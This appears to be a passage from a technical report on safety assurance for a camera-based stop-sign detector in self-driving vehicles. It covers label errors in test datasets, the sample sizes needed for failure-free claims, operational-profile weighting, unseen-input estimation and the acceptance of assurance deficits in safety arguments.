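where $p$ is the share of correct tags and each $e$ is an error rate. If the road-sign detector misses 12% of signs in images tagged as heavy rain and 3% in the rest, and 60% of the heavy-rain tags are right, it really misses 18% in heavy rain. The paper used a more general version and estimated $p$ from only 60 hand-checked samples per attribute. The correction raised the error for women in hats from 38% to 61%, much closer to the truth. For people with hats and no beard it overshot, giving 69% when the true figure was 51%. The formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, and a dark or blurred picture may well confuse both.

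Large models now do much of this tagging. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a vision-language model tagged 7,450 frames from Waymo's driving data. Its tags matched human tags in 100% of frames for time of day, 89% for visibility, 84% for weather, 82% for road structure and 77% for type of scenario. If the mismatches were independent, all five tags would match in only 47% of frames, so in a grid built from these attributes, more than half the frames would be in a different cell from the one people would choose.

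The same project used simple colour rules to label traffic lights. The rules' labels matched human labels on 97.8% of 11,318 lights, but in two of the three test batches the rules found only 42% and 59% of the yellow lights. Looser rules found 87% of the yellow lights in one batch, but only 6% of the lights they marked yellow were yellow. The project therefore used human labellers for yellow lights.

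### Random and systematic errors

Extra labellers are a good remedy for random errors, such as a tired labeller clicking "no entry" instead of "stop". If three people choose independently between two answers and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Systematic errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading instruction, so all three people choose the same wrong label.

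Suppose the road-sign team's labellers follow a guideline to draw a box around only the visible part of each sign, although Data Requirement 3 requires a box around the whole sign. A stop sign 40 metres away with its left half behind a hedge gets a box half the proper width. If the software estimates distance from the width of the box, it will place the sign 80 metres away. Nearly all the labels for half-hidden signs are wrong, but none of those for unobstructed signs are.

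Sometimes two labelling conventions are both reasonable. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) compared a model's estimates of vehicle size with human labels in Waymo's data. Some differences arose because the model predicted factory dimensions, whereas the labels may include wing mirrors and antennas. Either convention is fine for recognising a car, but passing one in a tight gap requires dimensions that include the mirrors.

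Labellers overlook some hidden objects, but they may also label objects that the camera can't see. *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong labels in its test portion of the KITTI street scenes, and some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden in the image. A camera-based detector can't reasonably find these, so the test counts misses that are poor evidence of its ability.

### How often labels are wrong

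In the best-known survey of test labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five online workers, using only a sample for the two largest collections. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick sketches.

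The figure for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was 5.8%. But when experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the models had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which brought the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. (In more than half of these, the given label was right but a second one also applied.)

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, it moved NASNet from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic errors in the labels. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because the proposed corrections came from a related network, ResNet-50, and the comparison includes only pictures where the workers accepted them.

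Object detection adds another kind of error, the missing box, which recent studies find is the most common. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had missing or badly placed boxes, depending on which pedestrians were counted. The 18% figure uses a minimum size of 25 pixels. Raising the minimum to 40 pixels leaves 129 errors, or about 13% by the same formula.

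*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabels four datasets. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images from each for objects that the old and new labels had missed. The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% ± 1.3 | 11.6% ± 0.8 |
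| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% ± 1.7 | 9.3% ± 1.3 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% ± 1.0 | 6.1% ± 0.7 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% ± 0.6 | 3.8% ± 0.3 |

KITTI's figure is so high partly because it includes areas that the original labellers deliberately left unlabelled. Most of the missing boxes are for small objects. Relabelling KITTI's training images revealed 22,710 missing boxes, but only 961 were at least 40 pixels high and had at least 80% agreement on the class. The smaller number isn't very reassuring for a road-sign team, because a stop sign 80 metres away may be only 16 pixels wide.

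The missing labels are also concentrated among objects that are hard to see. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a correction of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes to the existing 566. All but five of the new boxes were for cars, most of them heavily hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the picture. A check limited to clear, nearby objects would therefore have made the labels look much better than they were.

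Software finds only some of these errors. In the 2025 pedestrian study, the detection methods missed up to 66% of them. The best method in the 2026 study ranked a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. At its best setting, it found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes. Simple human correction can also make the labels worse. In the 2025 study, corrections based only on 11 people's answers to the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors, more than they removed.

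People reviewing automatic labels may also accept a proposed label when they are unsure. Abbaspour and colleagues describe driving-data pipelines in which models produce the first labels for objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs. Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect of proposed labels by asking people to classify objects with and without them. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of people choosing the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points. They found no such increase for KITTI, where the classes may be easier to tell apart.

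### Majority vote or adjudication

Adjudication is an alternative to voting used in medicine. Experts first judge each case alone, then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 1,813 photographs of the retina, which three specialists graded for diabetic eye disease.

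The majority vote missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 cases that the specialists later agreed were moderate or worse. Adjudication raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered the grade of only 16, so the vote systematically tended to understate the disease. Adding a fourth or fifth specialist with the same habits would probably not have corrected this bias.

The discussions also revealed why the specialists had disagreed. Dust on a camera lens can look like a tiny swelling in a blood vessel, and it appears in the same place in picture after picture. The choice between grading disease as mild or moderate sometimes depended on whether a red dot was a swelling or a bleed. For a related condition, some specialists had looked for signs of disease within twice the intended distance from the centre of vision. Once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions, many of the disagreements disappeared.

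AMLAS cites this study as showing that the same model made 30% fewer errors (for example, 7% instead of 10%) when measured against adjudicated labels rather than the majority vote. However, the study's main comparison doesn't show such a gain. It uses the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the model gives every diseased eye a higher score than every healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the final model's area was 0.986 with either set of labels, and an older model's fell from 0.952 to 0.942 with the adjudicated ones. Better labels make a measured result more trustworthy, but they can lower it as well as raise it.

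Adjudication is expensive, so the team adjudicated only the separate test set and the roughly 0.2% of development images that it used to choose the model's settings. But consensus can't supply information that an image lacks. For example, the specialists used fatty deposits to judge whether the centre of the retina was swollen, although a proper diagnosis generally needs three-dimensional images.

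### What label errors do to verification

If 1% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to fail 1% of the time. A team therefore can't show a failure rate of 0.1% just by comparing the model's answers with the labels. It also has to review the disagreements to find out whether the model or the label was wrong.

Some errors survive even this. Take a task with two possible answers, and let $e$ be the model's true failure rate, $q$ the share of wrong labels, and $s$ the share of cases where both are wrong. The rate of disagreement is

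$$d = (e - s) + (q - s).$$

Correctly adjudicating every disagreement between the model and the label reveals $e - s$ but not $s$, because in the cases that make up $s$ both give the same wrong answer and nobody reviews them. The table gives an example with 100,000 test images, 1,000 of which have wrong labels.

| Model | True failures | Disagreements with labels | Failures found by adjudication |
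|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fails on 0.1% of images, independently of the label errors | 100 | 1,098 | 99 |
| Reproduces half of the label errors, otherwise perfect | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The third model fails five times as often as the 0.1% target allows. However, its measured failure rate is half that of the perfect model before adjudication and zero afterwards. This can easily happen when the same guideline or automatic labeller produced both the training and test labels.

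Detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had probably learned which objects its labellers tended to leave out. Penquitt and colleagues compared such detectors with general-purpose ones that take the names of objects as text. Scoring against new labels instead of the originals lowered one trained detector's average precision from 78.5% to 27.3% and raised that of the general-purpose Grounding DINO from 29.2% to 39.4%, which put it ahead. Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings were largely stable across the four datasets, but a safety requirement such as a minimum score of 0.90 depends on the score itself, which changed a great deal.

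The road-sign detector's false-alarm limit of 1% of frames is especially sensitive to missing labels. If labellers missed a real stop sign in 1% of frames, the test would count a perfect detector's correct detections of those signs as false alarms. The perfect detector would fail, while a detector that missed the same signs could pass.

To look for shared errors, the team has to check some cases where the model and the label agree. For the third model in the table, a random sample of 1,000 agreements would contain about five wrong answers. Reviewers would recognise these errors only if they used something better than the original guideline, such as a sharper image or a surveyed position for the sign.

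### What an accuracy claim should contain

Checking a random sample of labels does not give enough evidence to support a claim about a single cell. A random sample of 1,000 road-sign images would average less than one image for each of the 1,728 cells and might contain no images of heavy rain.

The team needs an estimated error rate with an interval for each cell, or at least for each group of cells that matters to safety. For example, if reviewers check 200 signs in heavy rain and find four wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5%. The team needs a similar estimate for the tags. Reviewers also have to search whole images, because checking existing boxes can't reveal a missing one.

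*CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam footage from around the world, provides a useful model for checking labels. It drew 225 video segments at random from groups defined by continent and by day or night. A reviewer who had not added the video watched each segment without seeing the existing labels, so those labels could not influence the reviewer's judgement. Some of the samples were very small, though, with only five segments for South America at night. If a fifth of the labels in that group were wrong, a sample of five would still contain no errors about a third of the time.

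An interval accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, so the claim also needs an argument about systematic error. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for accuracy. Agreement among several labellers mainly addresses random slips, and expert review helps if the experts don't share the labellers' assumptions. Diverse sources of data are better suited to systematic errors. The road-sign team could compare its labels with a highway authority's record of stop sign locations, which doesn't depend on what anyone could see in the image. If the record lists a sign at a junction and the labels show none, the team should examine that junction even if every labeller and the detector agree that there is no sign.

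## What a given number of samples can show

Even with perfect labels, a test shows only how the detector performed on a finite set of pictures, but the safety case must include a claim about how the detector will perform on the pictures it receives on the road.

### The measured failure rate and the real one

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd write that claim as a formula. Let $i$ be an input, $M(i)$ the model's output for it, and $G$ the guarantee that the output must meet, such as placing a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Let $A$ be the assumptions about the inputs, such as a working camera, and $p(i \mid A)$ the probability of meeting input $i$ when they hold. The model is acceptably safe if

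$$\sum_i p(i \mid A)\,\mathbf{1}[G(i, M(i))] \ge AC,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the guarantee holds and 0 otherwise, and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If $AC$ is 95%, the real failure rate may be at most 5%.

Nobody knows $p(i \mid A)$ for an open road. A team can measure the share of its samples on which the model fails, but this measure gives every sample the same weight. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between this estimate and the real failure rate the "assurance gap".

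Suppose the road-sign detector misses 2% of stop signs in ordinary weather and 20% in heavy rain. If 10% of the test pictures show heavy rain, the measured miss rate is 3.8%, which is within the limit. On a route where 30% of the driving is in heavy rain, the same detector misses 7.4%. Testing on more pictures in the same proportions would only make the 3.8% estimate more precise.

The gap also arises because teams often can't directly observe whether the guarantee holds and instead measure a property they believe is correlated with it. The road-sign team, for example, measures how well two boxes overlap in the image, although the guarantee is stated in metres.

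*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) treats this uncertainty as a form of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. ISO 21448 requires the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios to meet the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). Statistics can quantify the part of that confidence that depends on chance in the choice of samples.

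### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the detector misses a share $p$ of stop signs in heavy rain. If the team tests it on $n$ independent random examples, the chance that it finds them all is $(1-p)^n$. The team can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The boundary is at $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

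because $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Equivalently, $n$ successes without a failure bound the failure rate at about $3/n$. (The 95% means that a detector over the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a detector that passed is good.)

For a miss rate of 5%, the exact formula gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 failure-free samples. For 0.1% it needs 2,995.

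Data Requirement 5 concerns all 1,728 cells of the road-sign grid. Showing a miss rate below 5% in every cell takes 59 samples per cell, or $1{,}728 \times 59 = 101{,}952$ in total, about twice the whole dataset. These must all be stop signs that the developers kept out of training, so only a small part of the existing dataset could count. Showing a rate below 0.1% in every cell would take about 5.2 million samples.

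Real testing would need more samples than this, because even good detectors occasionally miss signs. After one miss, the team needs 93 samples instead of 59. A detector that misses 1% of signs in every cell would still miss at least one of the 59 in about 773 cells (45%).

A cell where the detector's miss rate is too high can also pass by chance. If the detector missed exactly 5% of signs in every cell, about 84 cells would still show no failures. A simple correction for the number of cells raises the requirement to 204 failure-free samples per cell, or 352,512 in total, for 95% confidence that no cell has a miss rate above 5%.

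The team needs far fewer images if it makes a weaker claim. A well-chosen set of 25 images covers every pair of levels, so 59 such sets, each with new images, cover every pair at least 59 times with 1,475 images. If the detector found every sign, the team could claim a miss rate below 5% for heavy rain in the dark, but only as an average over the fog, glare, obscuration and damage in those images.

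### Why video frames don't count separately

At 30 frames a second, 59 frames last about two seconds. They probably show the same sign behind the same hedge in the same rain. If the detector finds the sign in the first frame, it will very likely find it in the next, so the other 58 successes add little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped samples. With $m$ frames of each sign, $n$ frames are worth about

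$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same sign. An approach from 80 metres gives about 180 frames. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth two independent samples.

Ignoring the correlation can also make the whole vehicle look much safer than it is. Suppose the vehicle fails to stop only if the detector misses a sign in five particular frames. Multiplying the five 5% miss rates gives a failure probability of $0.05^5$, or about 3 in ten million. But a detector that misses a sign in one frame because the sign is dirty will probably miss it in all five.

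Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned movement. They count each decision, rather than each camera sample, as one observation, but call independence approximate "at best" because successive decisions may be linked. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

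For the road-sign team, a better unit is one approach to one sign. An approach passes if the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of its frames. If 59 independent approaches all passed, the team could claim that at least 95% of approaches pass. Approaches from the same street on the same afternoon are not fully independent, however.

The team should also record whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed event. Salako and Muhammad show that a log without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. The detector has different limits for missed and phantom stop signs, so the team can't tell from a combined failure count whether the detector meets either limit.

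### Weighting cells by expected use

Testing every cell separately is expensive partly because a cell that the vehicle meets once in ten years needs as many samples as one it meets every day. The alternative is a single claim about the whole of the vehicle's use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the overall failure probability as

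$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the failure probability in cell $i$ and $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile.

When cells are weighted by how often the vehicle will encounter them, rare cells add little to $\lambda$. If the 1,000 rarest cells on the road-sign grid account for 0.5% of the stop signs that the vehicle will pass, the team can leave them untested and assume that the detector misses every sign there, which adds half a percentage point to $\lambda$. A random sample of actual encounters already has roughly the right weights, and 59 encounters without a miss are enough to support an overall miss rate of at most 5%. As with a learning curve, however, this average can hide complete failure in a rare condition.

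The percentage of scenarios tested doesn't account for how likely each scenario is in real driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of a crash stays unknown even after tests have covered 100% of the listed scenarios. It also cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Tests aimed at unusual scenarios may find many such faults, but correcting them would hardly change the failure rate. However, Zhao and colleagues find that neither scenario tests nor random driving is always better at improving safety.

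The cells that Dong and colleagues use are much smaller than "heavy rain, no fog". Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into regions so small that every input in a region should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each region's weight by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Test the model on random inputs within each region to estimate its failure probability there.
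4. Combine the results into an overall estimate with an upper bound.

They first tried this on a toy problem with points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. The method put the failure probability at 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. (The bound fits their formula only if the reported variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.)

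An upper bound so far below the measured error is suspicious. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity directly. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness to small changes, but the treatment of empty cells is a likely cause. In a cell with no data, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very poorly in some regions.

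The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each image into a few numbers, estimated the weights from those, and tested only small neighbourhoods around images they already had. This avoids guessing labels for empty cells, but the result does not cover conditions absent from the collection.

They also applied the method to a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, including stop signs. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Their estimates suggested that such training can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy this much, although it had helped in their other case studies.

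The method depends on seven assumptions. The road-sign dataset clearly violates the one about the operational profile, because the team balanced its classes and collected its images in Germany. The team could estimate new weights from British driving footage, which would need weather and lighting tags but no sign labels. Dong and colleagues also assume that the estimated weights and failure rates are all independent, which they admit is hard to justify in practice.

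Later versions deal mainly with language models and account for uncertainty more carefully. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights types of task by use and starts from a set of prior beliefs instead of one, so the result is a range. It still assumes that tasks are independent and that each runs in a fresh session.

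*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) also treats the weights as uncertain, because a short usage log rarely justifies one prior belief about use. It relies on the imprecise Dirichlet model. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged encounters fall in category $k$, that model puts the expected weight between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ sets how much influence the prior has. With $s = 2$ and a log of 98 stop signs, none in heavy rain, the weight of heavy rain is between 0 and 2%. An assessor who assumed the worst would add two percentage points to the failure rate.

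### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, concerns kinds of input that the sample doesn't contain at all. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample of size $n$, the probability that the next input is of a new kind is about

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because $f_1$ of the $n$ samples are the only ones of their kind, so if one sample is removed at random, the rest contain none of its kind with probability $f_1/n$. The next input should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

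*STADS* (2018) applies this to a program that tests image software by feeding it random files. A "kind" is a path through the code, together with whether the software crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, 447 paths had occurred once, so the chance that the next file would take a new path was about 7 in a million. No file had caused a crash, so any crash would count as a new kind. The estimated upper limit on the chance that the next file would cause a crash was therefore also 7 in a million.

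A road-sign team can't use the estimated probability of a new cell as a limit on failures in this way, because a detector can miss a sign even in a cell that the team has sampled many times.

The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a separate kind. The figures below are for an invented random sample of 10,000 stop signs on British roads.

| What counts as a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated share unseen |
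|---|---|---|
| One of four levels of rain | 0 | 0% |
| One of the 1,728 cells | 120 | 1.2% |
| A cell and a type of background | 900 | 9% |
| An exact place and time | 10,000 | 100% |

None of these rows is wrong, but a team must know which differences affect the detector to choose between them. If the kinds don't distinguish clean lenses from dirty ones, a smeared picture of a familiar cell counts as already seen. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, observe that one can always find a new type of driving scenario, so an estimate of zero may only mean that the kinds are too broad.

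*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this dependence in real data from body-worn motion sensors. The same 1,533 recordings were divided first into 14 activities, then into 44 categories by also separating them by sensor tilt, and then into 78 by also separating them by intensity of movement. The estimated share of use that falls in categories with too few examples rose with each finer division.

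Pal and colleagues divided another sensor dataset still more finely and found that about 95% of use fell in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for hospital admissions and take this as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but dividing either dataset differently could have given other figures. They also computed these shares from observed frequencies, which give zero weight to unseen kinds, the ones Good-Turing is meant to estimate.

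Repeated frames distort the estimate too. If every sign appears in 180 frames, no kind occurs exactly once, so the formula gives an unseen share of zero after a single drive. The team again has to count approaches rather than frames.

Even with good samples, the estimate can be rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's expected squared error is about $0.61/n$ in the worst case. For 10,000 samples, this means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 1.2%. The error is often smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution.

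### Which rates are within reach

The table gives the failure-free evidence needed at 95% confidence, assuming independent samples drawn from actual use, or from use within each cell.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The detector misses under 5% of stop signs overall | 59 signs |
| It misses under 1% overall | 299 signs |
| It misses under 0.1% overall | 2,995 signs |
| It misses under 5% in each cell, judged separately | 101,952 signs |
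| It misses under 0.1% in each cell, judged separately | About 5.2 million signs |
| It causes under one failure per million hours | About 3 million hours |

A well-funded team could support any of the three overall claims, although the 0.1% claim would need very accurate labels. Claims for individual cells are realistic for only a few cells, and a hazard analysis can help choose which.

The last row uses the limit from the earlier example of a quantitative standard, one failure per million hours. To show this without a failure, one vehicle would have to drive around the clock for about 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need 300 days. If the developers retrained the detector during that time, the evidence would apply to the old version. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for counting earlier driving as evidence for the new version, but these depend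 on assumptions about the update, for example that it is an improvement. For rates this low, a team needs other evidence too, such as evidence that a second sensor's failures are largely independent of the camera's.

However many samples are collected, they cannot support a claim about conditions that their source excludes. Three million failure-free hours in Germany would not show how often the detector misses a worn "STOP" marking or a half-hidden sign on a British lane with high hedges.

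## Assurance deficits and the arguments that accept them

The road-sign team can't test every cell of its grid, and it may never have enough photographs of heavy rain. Somebody has to decide whether the safety case is good enough despite those gaps. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to make that decision explicit. It defines an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence, and it puts the justification for accepting such gaps in a separate confidence argument.

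An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge rather than a known fault. A team has a deficit when nobody knows whether the detector misses stop signs in heavy rain. If tests show that it does, the team has a hazard to deal with. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues give the example of a program that must always return a value, when nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The analysis might support or refute the claim that the program always returns a value, so a list of deficits also shows where to look for counter-evidence.

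### Why confidence has its own argument

Any test result can mislead. The testers may have chosen poor test cases, departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version of the software, and somebody may have corrupted the results afterwards. Safety cases have to address these doubts, and in 2011 they usually did so in the same argument that explained how the system controls its hazards.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues object that this makes arguments long and rambling. Authors include anything that might be relevant to safety, some of it "just in case", and neither they nor their reviewers notice when something essential is missing. On this basis, a road-sign argument would include the labellers' training certificates and the version number of the labelling tool.

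Their remedy is to restrict the safety argument to claims that concern the system or its parts and have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. "The detector finds stop signs in heavy rain" is such a claim. "The labellers received training" is a reason to trust the test data, so it goes in the confidence argument. They report from preliminary experience that separating the two makes arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they give no measurements.

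### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point marks the place in a safety argument where a confidence argument is attached. In a GSN diagram, it is a small black rectangle on the line between two elements. There are three kinds, one for each type of assertion an author can make by drawing such a line.

| Kind | What the author asserts | Example for the road-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one | Meeting the precision minimum across the six features is enough for the detector to be robust on the road |
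| Context | A list, description or assumption is right for this use | The six features are the right ones for the vehicle's roads |
| Evidence | A test result or other item is enough to support the claim above it | The heavy-rain test shows that the detector works in heavy rain |

(The paper calls the last kind an "asserted solution", after the GSN word for evidence.)

For evidence and context, the confidence argument has to cover both trustworthiness and appropriateness. A heavy-rain test, for example, is trustworthy if the testers used the right version of the detector and calculated the score correctly, and appropriate if the rain in the pictures resembles the rain on the road. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues treat the two separately because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and a team could otherwise discuss version control at length without addressing whether the rain is realistic.

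### The pattern for accepting a deficit

The basic pattern has three claims for each assertion:

1. Credible support exists for it.
2. The team has identified the assurance deficits.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

The third claim divides again into one branch for each deficit. A deficit is acceptable if significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit, meaning that the conclusion would still hold even if the doubt were justified. The diagram requires at least one of these reasons and allows both.

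The paper's example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. Counter-evidence is unlikely because nobody has reported such faults in the software. The safety argument also has low sensitivity to this deficit because other parts of it rely on testing the pump itself, which would reveal a mismatch with the document. Another deficit is that a patient might alter the pump. The argument for accepting this deficit is that the patients are generally responsible and have no reported history of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

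The first claim is fairly easy to satisfy. A team can stop breaking it down once no reasonable observer would deny that an item offers positive evidence, and even weak evidence is positive. The third claim therefore needs most of the justification.

### Four responses, and how much effort to spend

A team that doesn't want to accept a deficit can respond in four ways. The examples in the middle column come from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, and the last column applies them to heavy rain.

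| What the team changes | General example | For heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| The system's design | Add a hardware backup | Give the vehicle a reliable map of stop signs |
| Its operation | Limit the conditions of use | Don't let the vehicle drive itself in heavy rain |
| The safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Drive past real signs under water sprayers on a test track |
| The evidence for confidence | Increase test coverage | Compare generated rain with real rain |

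The last two are easy to confuse. The track test would give the team a second reason to believe that the detector works in heavy rain. The comparison would give the team more reason to believe the test results it already has, but would not be direct evidence of safety.

Each response to an assurance deficit can introduce another. A map goes out of date, and a ban on driving in heavy rain works only if the vehicle can detect heavy rain, which may require a runtime monitor.

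No team can remove every deficit, because it could always gather more evidence. According to the paper, the effort should reflect the risk, which depends on how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the safety argument.

The damage depends on which claim is at stake. Suppose 2% of the stop signs on the vehicle's routes appear in heavy rain, the detector misses 5% of those in tests with generated images, and its overall miss rate comes out at 3%. If it really misses half of the signs in heavy rain, the overall rate is

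$$3\% + 2\% \times (50\% - 5\%) = 3.9\%,$$

which is still within the 5% allowed. A claim about the average is therefore not very sensitive to the quality of the generated rain. But Machine Learning Requirement 2 demands an average precision of at least 0.90 at every listed level of rain, and a detector that finds only half of the signs can't reach it. A team that tested sensitivity only against the average would accept a deficit that could put its passengers through a junction at speed on every second wet approach.

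### Too little heavy rain

The shortage of heavy-rain pictures in Hawkins's example is an assurance deficit, because the team can't tell how the detector behaves in heavy rain. The AI-generated pictures fill the cells but replace this deficit with another, which is whether generated rain can stand in for real rain. The confidence argument for the new pictures would look like this:

| Claim in the pattern | Applied to generated rain | Support in the BSI report |
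|---|---|---|
| Credible support exists | The pictures show convincing rain and correctly labelled signs | Inspection of a random sample |
| The team has identified the deficits | The team has listed the ways in which generated rain could differ from real rain | None described |
| Counter-evidence is unlikely | A test in real heavy rain would probably give the same result | None described |
| The argument has low sensitivity | The vehicle would be acceptably safe even if the result were different | The vehicle has other information channels, but there is no argument that they would be enough |

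The example is a simplified one, and a real project would presumably say more. Still, the spot-check supports only the first row.

Suppose the team inspects 100 generated pictures and finds nothing wrong. By the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the pictures would look wrong to its reviewers. This is useful against occasional failures, such as garbled lettering on a sign, but does little against a systematic flaw. If the generator never puts drops on the lens, all 100 pictures have the same fault, and reviewers who don't think of the lens will pass every one.

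If the generator paints rain onto a photograph that already has a label, the sign stays where it was and the old box still fits. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that synthetic data can reduce the risk of labelling errors, but add the risk that the pictures don't match the real environment closely enough. Triggering conditions that nobody knew about are also more likely to stay hidden, because generated rain contains only what the generator has learned to draw, while real rain comes with spray from lorries and headlights reflected in wet signs even if nobody thought of them.

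As with missing images, the danger is greatest when the verification data have the same flaw as the development data. Hawkins's team uses altered images for verification when it can't get real ones. A detector trained and tested on images with rain added by the same generator could do very well on both sets and still fail in real rain.

### Testing generated rain against real rain

The haze test in the BSI report illustrates the problem, because the haze is only a mathematical effect applied to the image. Paterson and colleagues explain that the method behind this test can prove that no haze below a given level will change the model's classification of any picture in the verification set. The proof applies only to the haze formula, so to use it in a safety case, the team still has to show that the formula represents fog well enough and what visibility in metres corresponds to the detector's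 haze limit of 0.5. Neither publication reports a comparison with pictures taken in real fog.

For rain, the team could run a paired test by photographing the same 100 stop signs on a dry day and in heavy rain, adding generated rain to the dry pictures, and running the detector on both sets of rainy pictures. The figures below are invented.

| | Found in real rain | Missed in real rain |
|---|---|---|
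| **Found in generated rain** | 78 | 14 |
| **Missed in generated rain** | 2 | 6 |

The detector misses 8% of the signs in generated rain and 20% in real rain. It misses 14 signs only in real rain and 2 only in generated rain. If the two kinds of rain were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand. Testing in generated rain also revealed only 6 of the 20 real failures, which is a separate weakness. Even if the miss rates were equal, the detector could be missing different signs for different reasons, and fixing the failures found in generated rain would then not fix the real ones.

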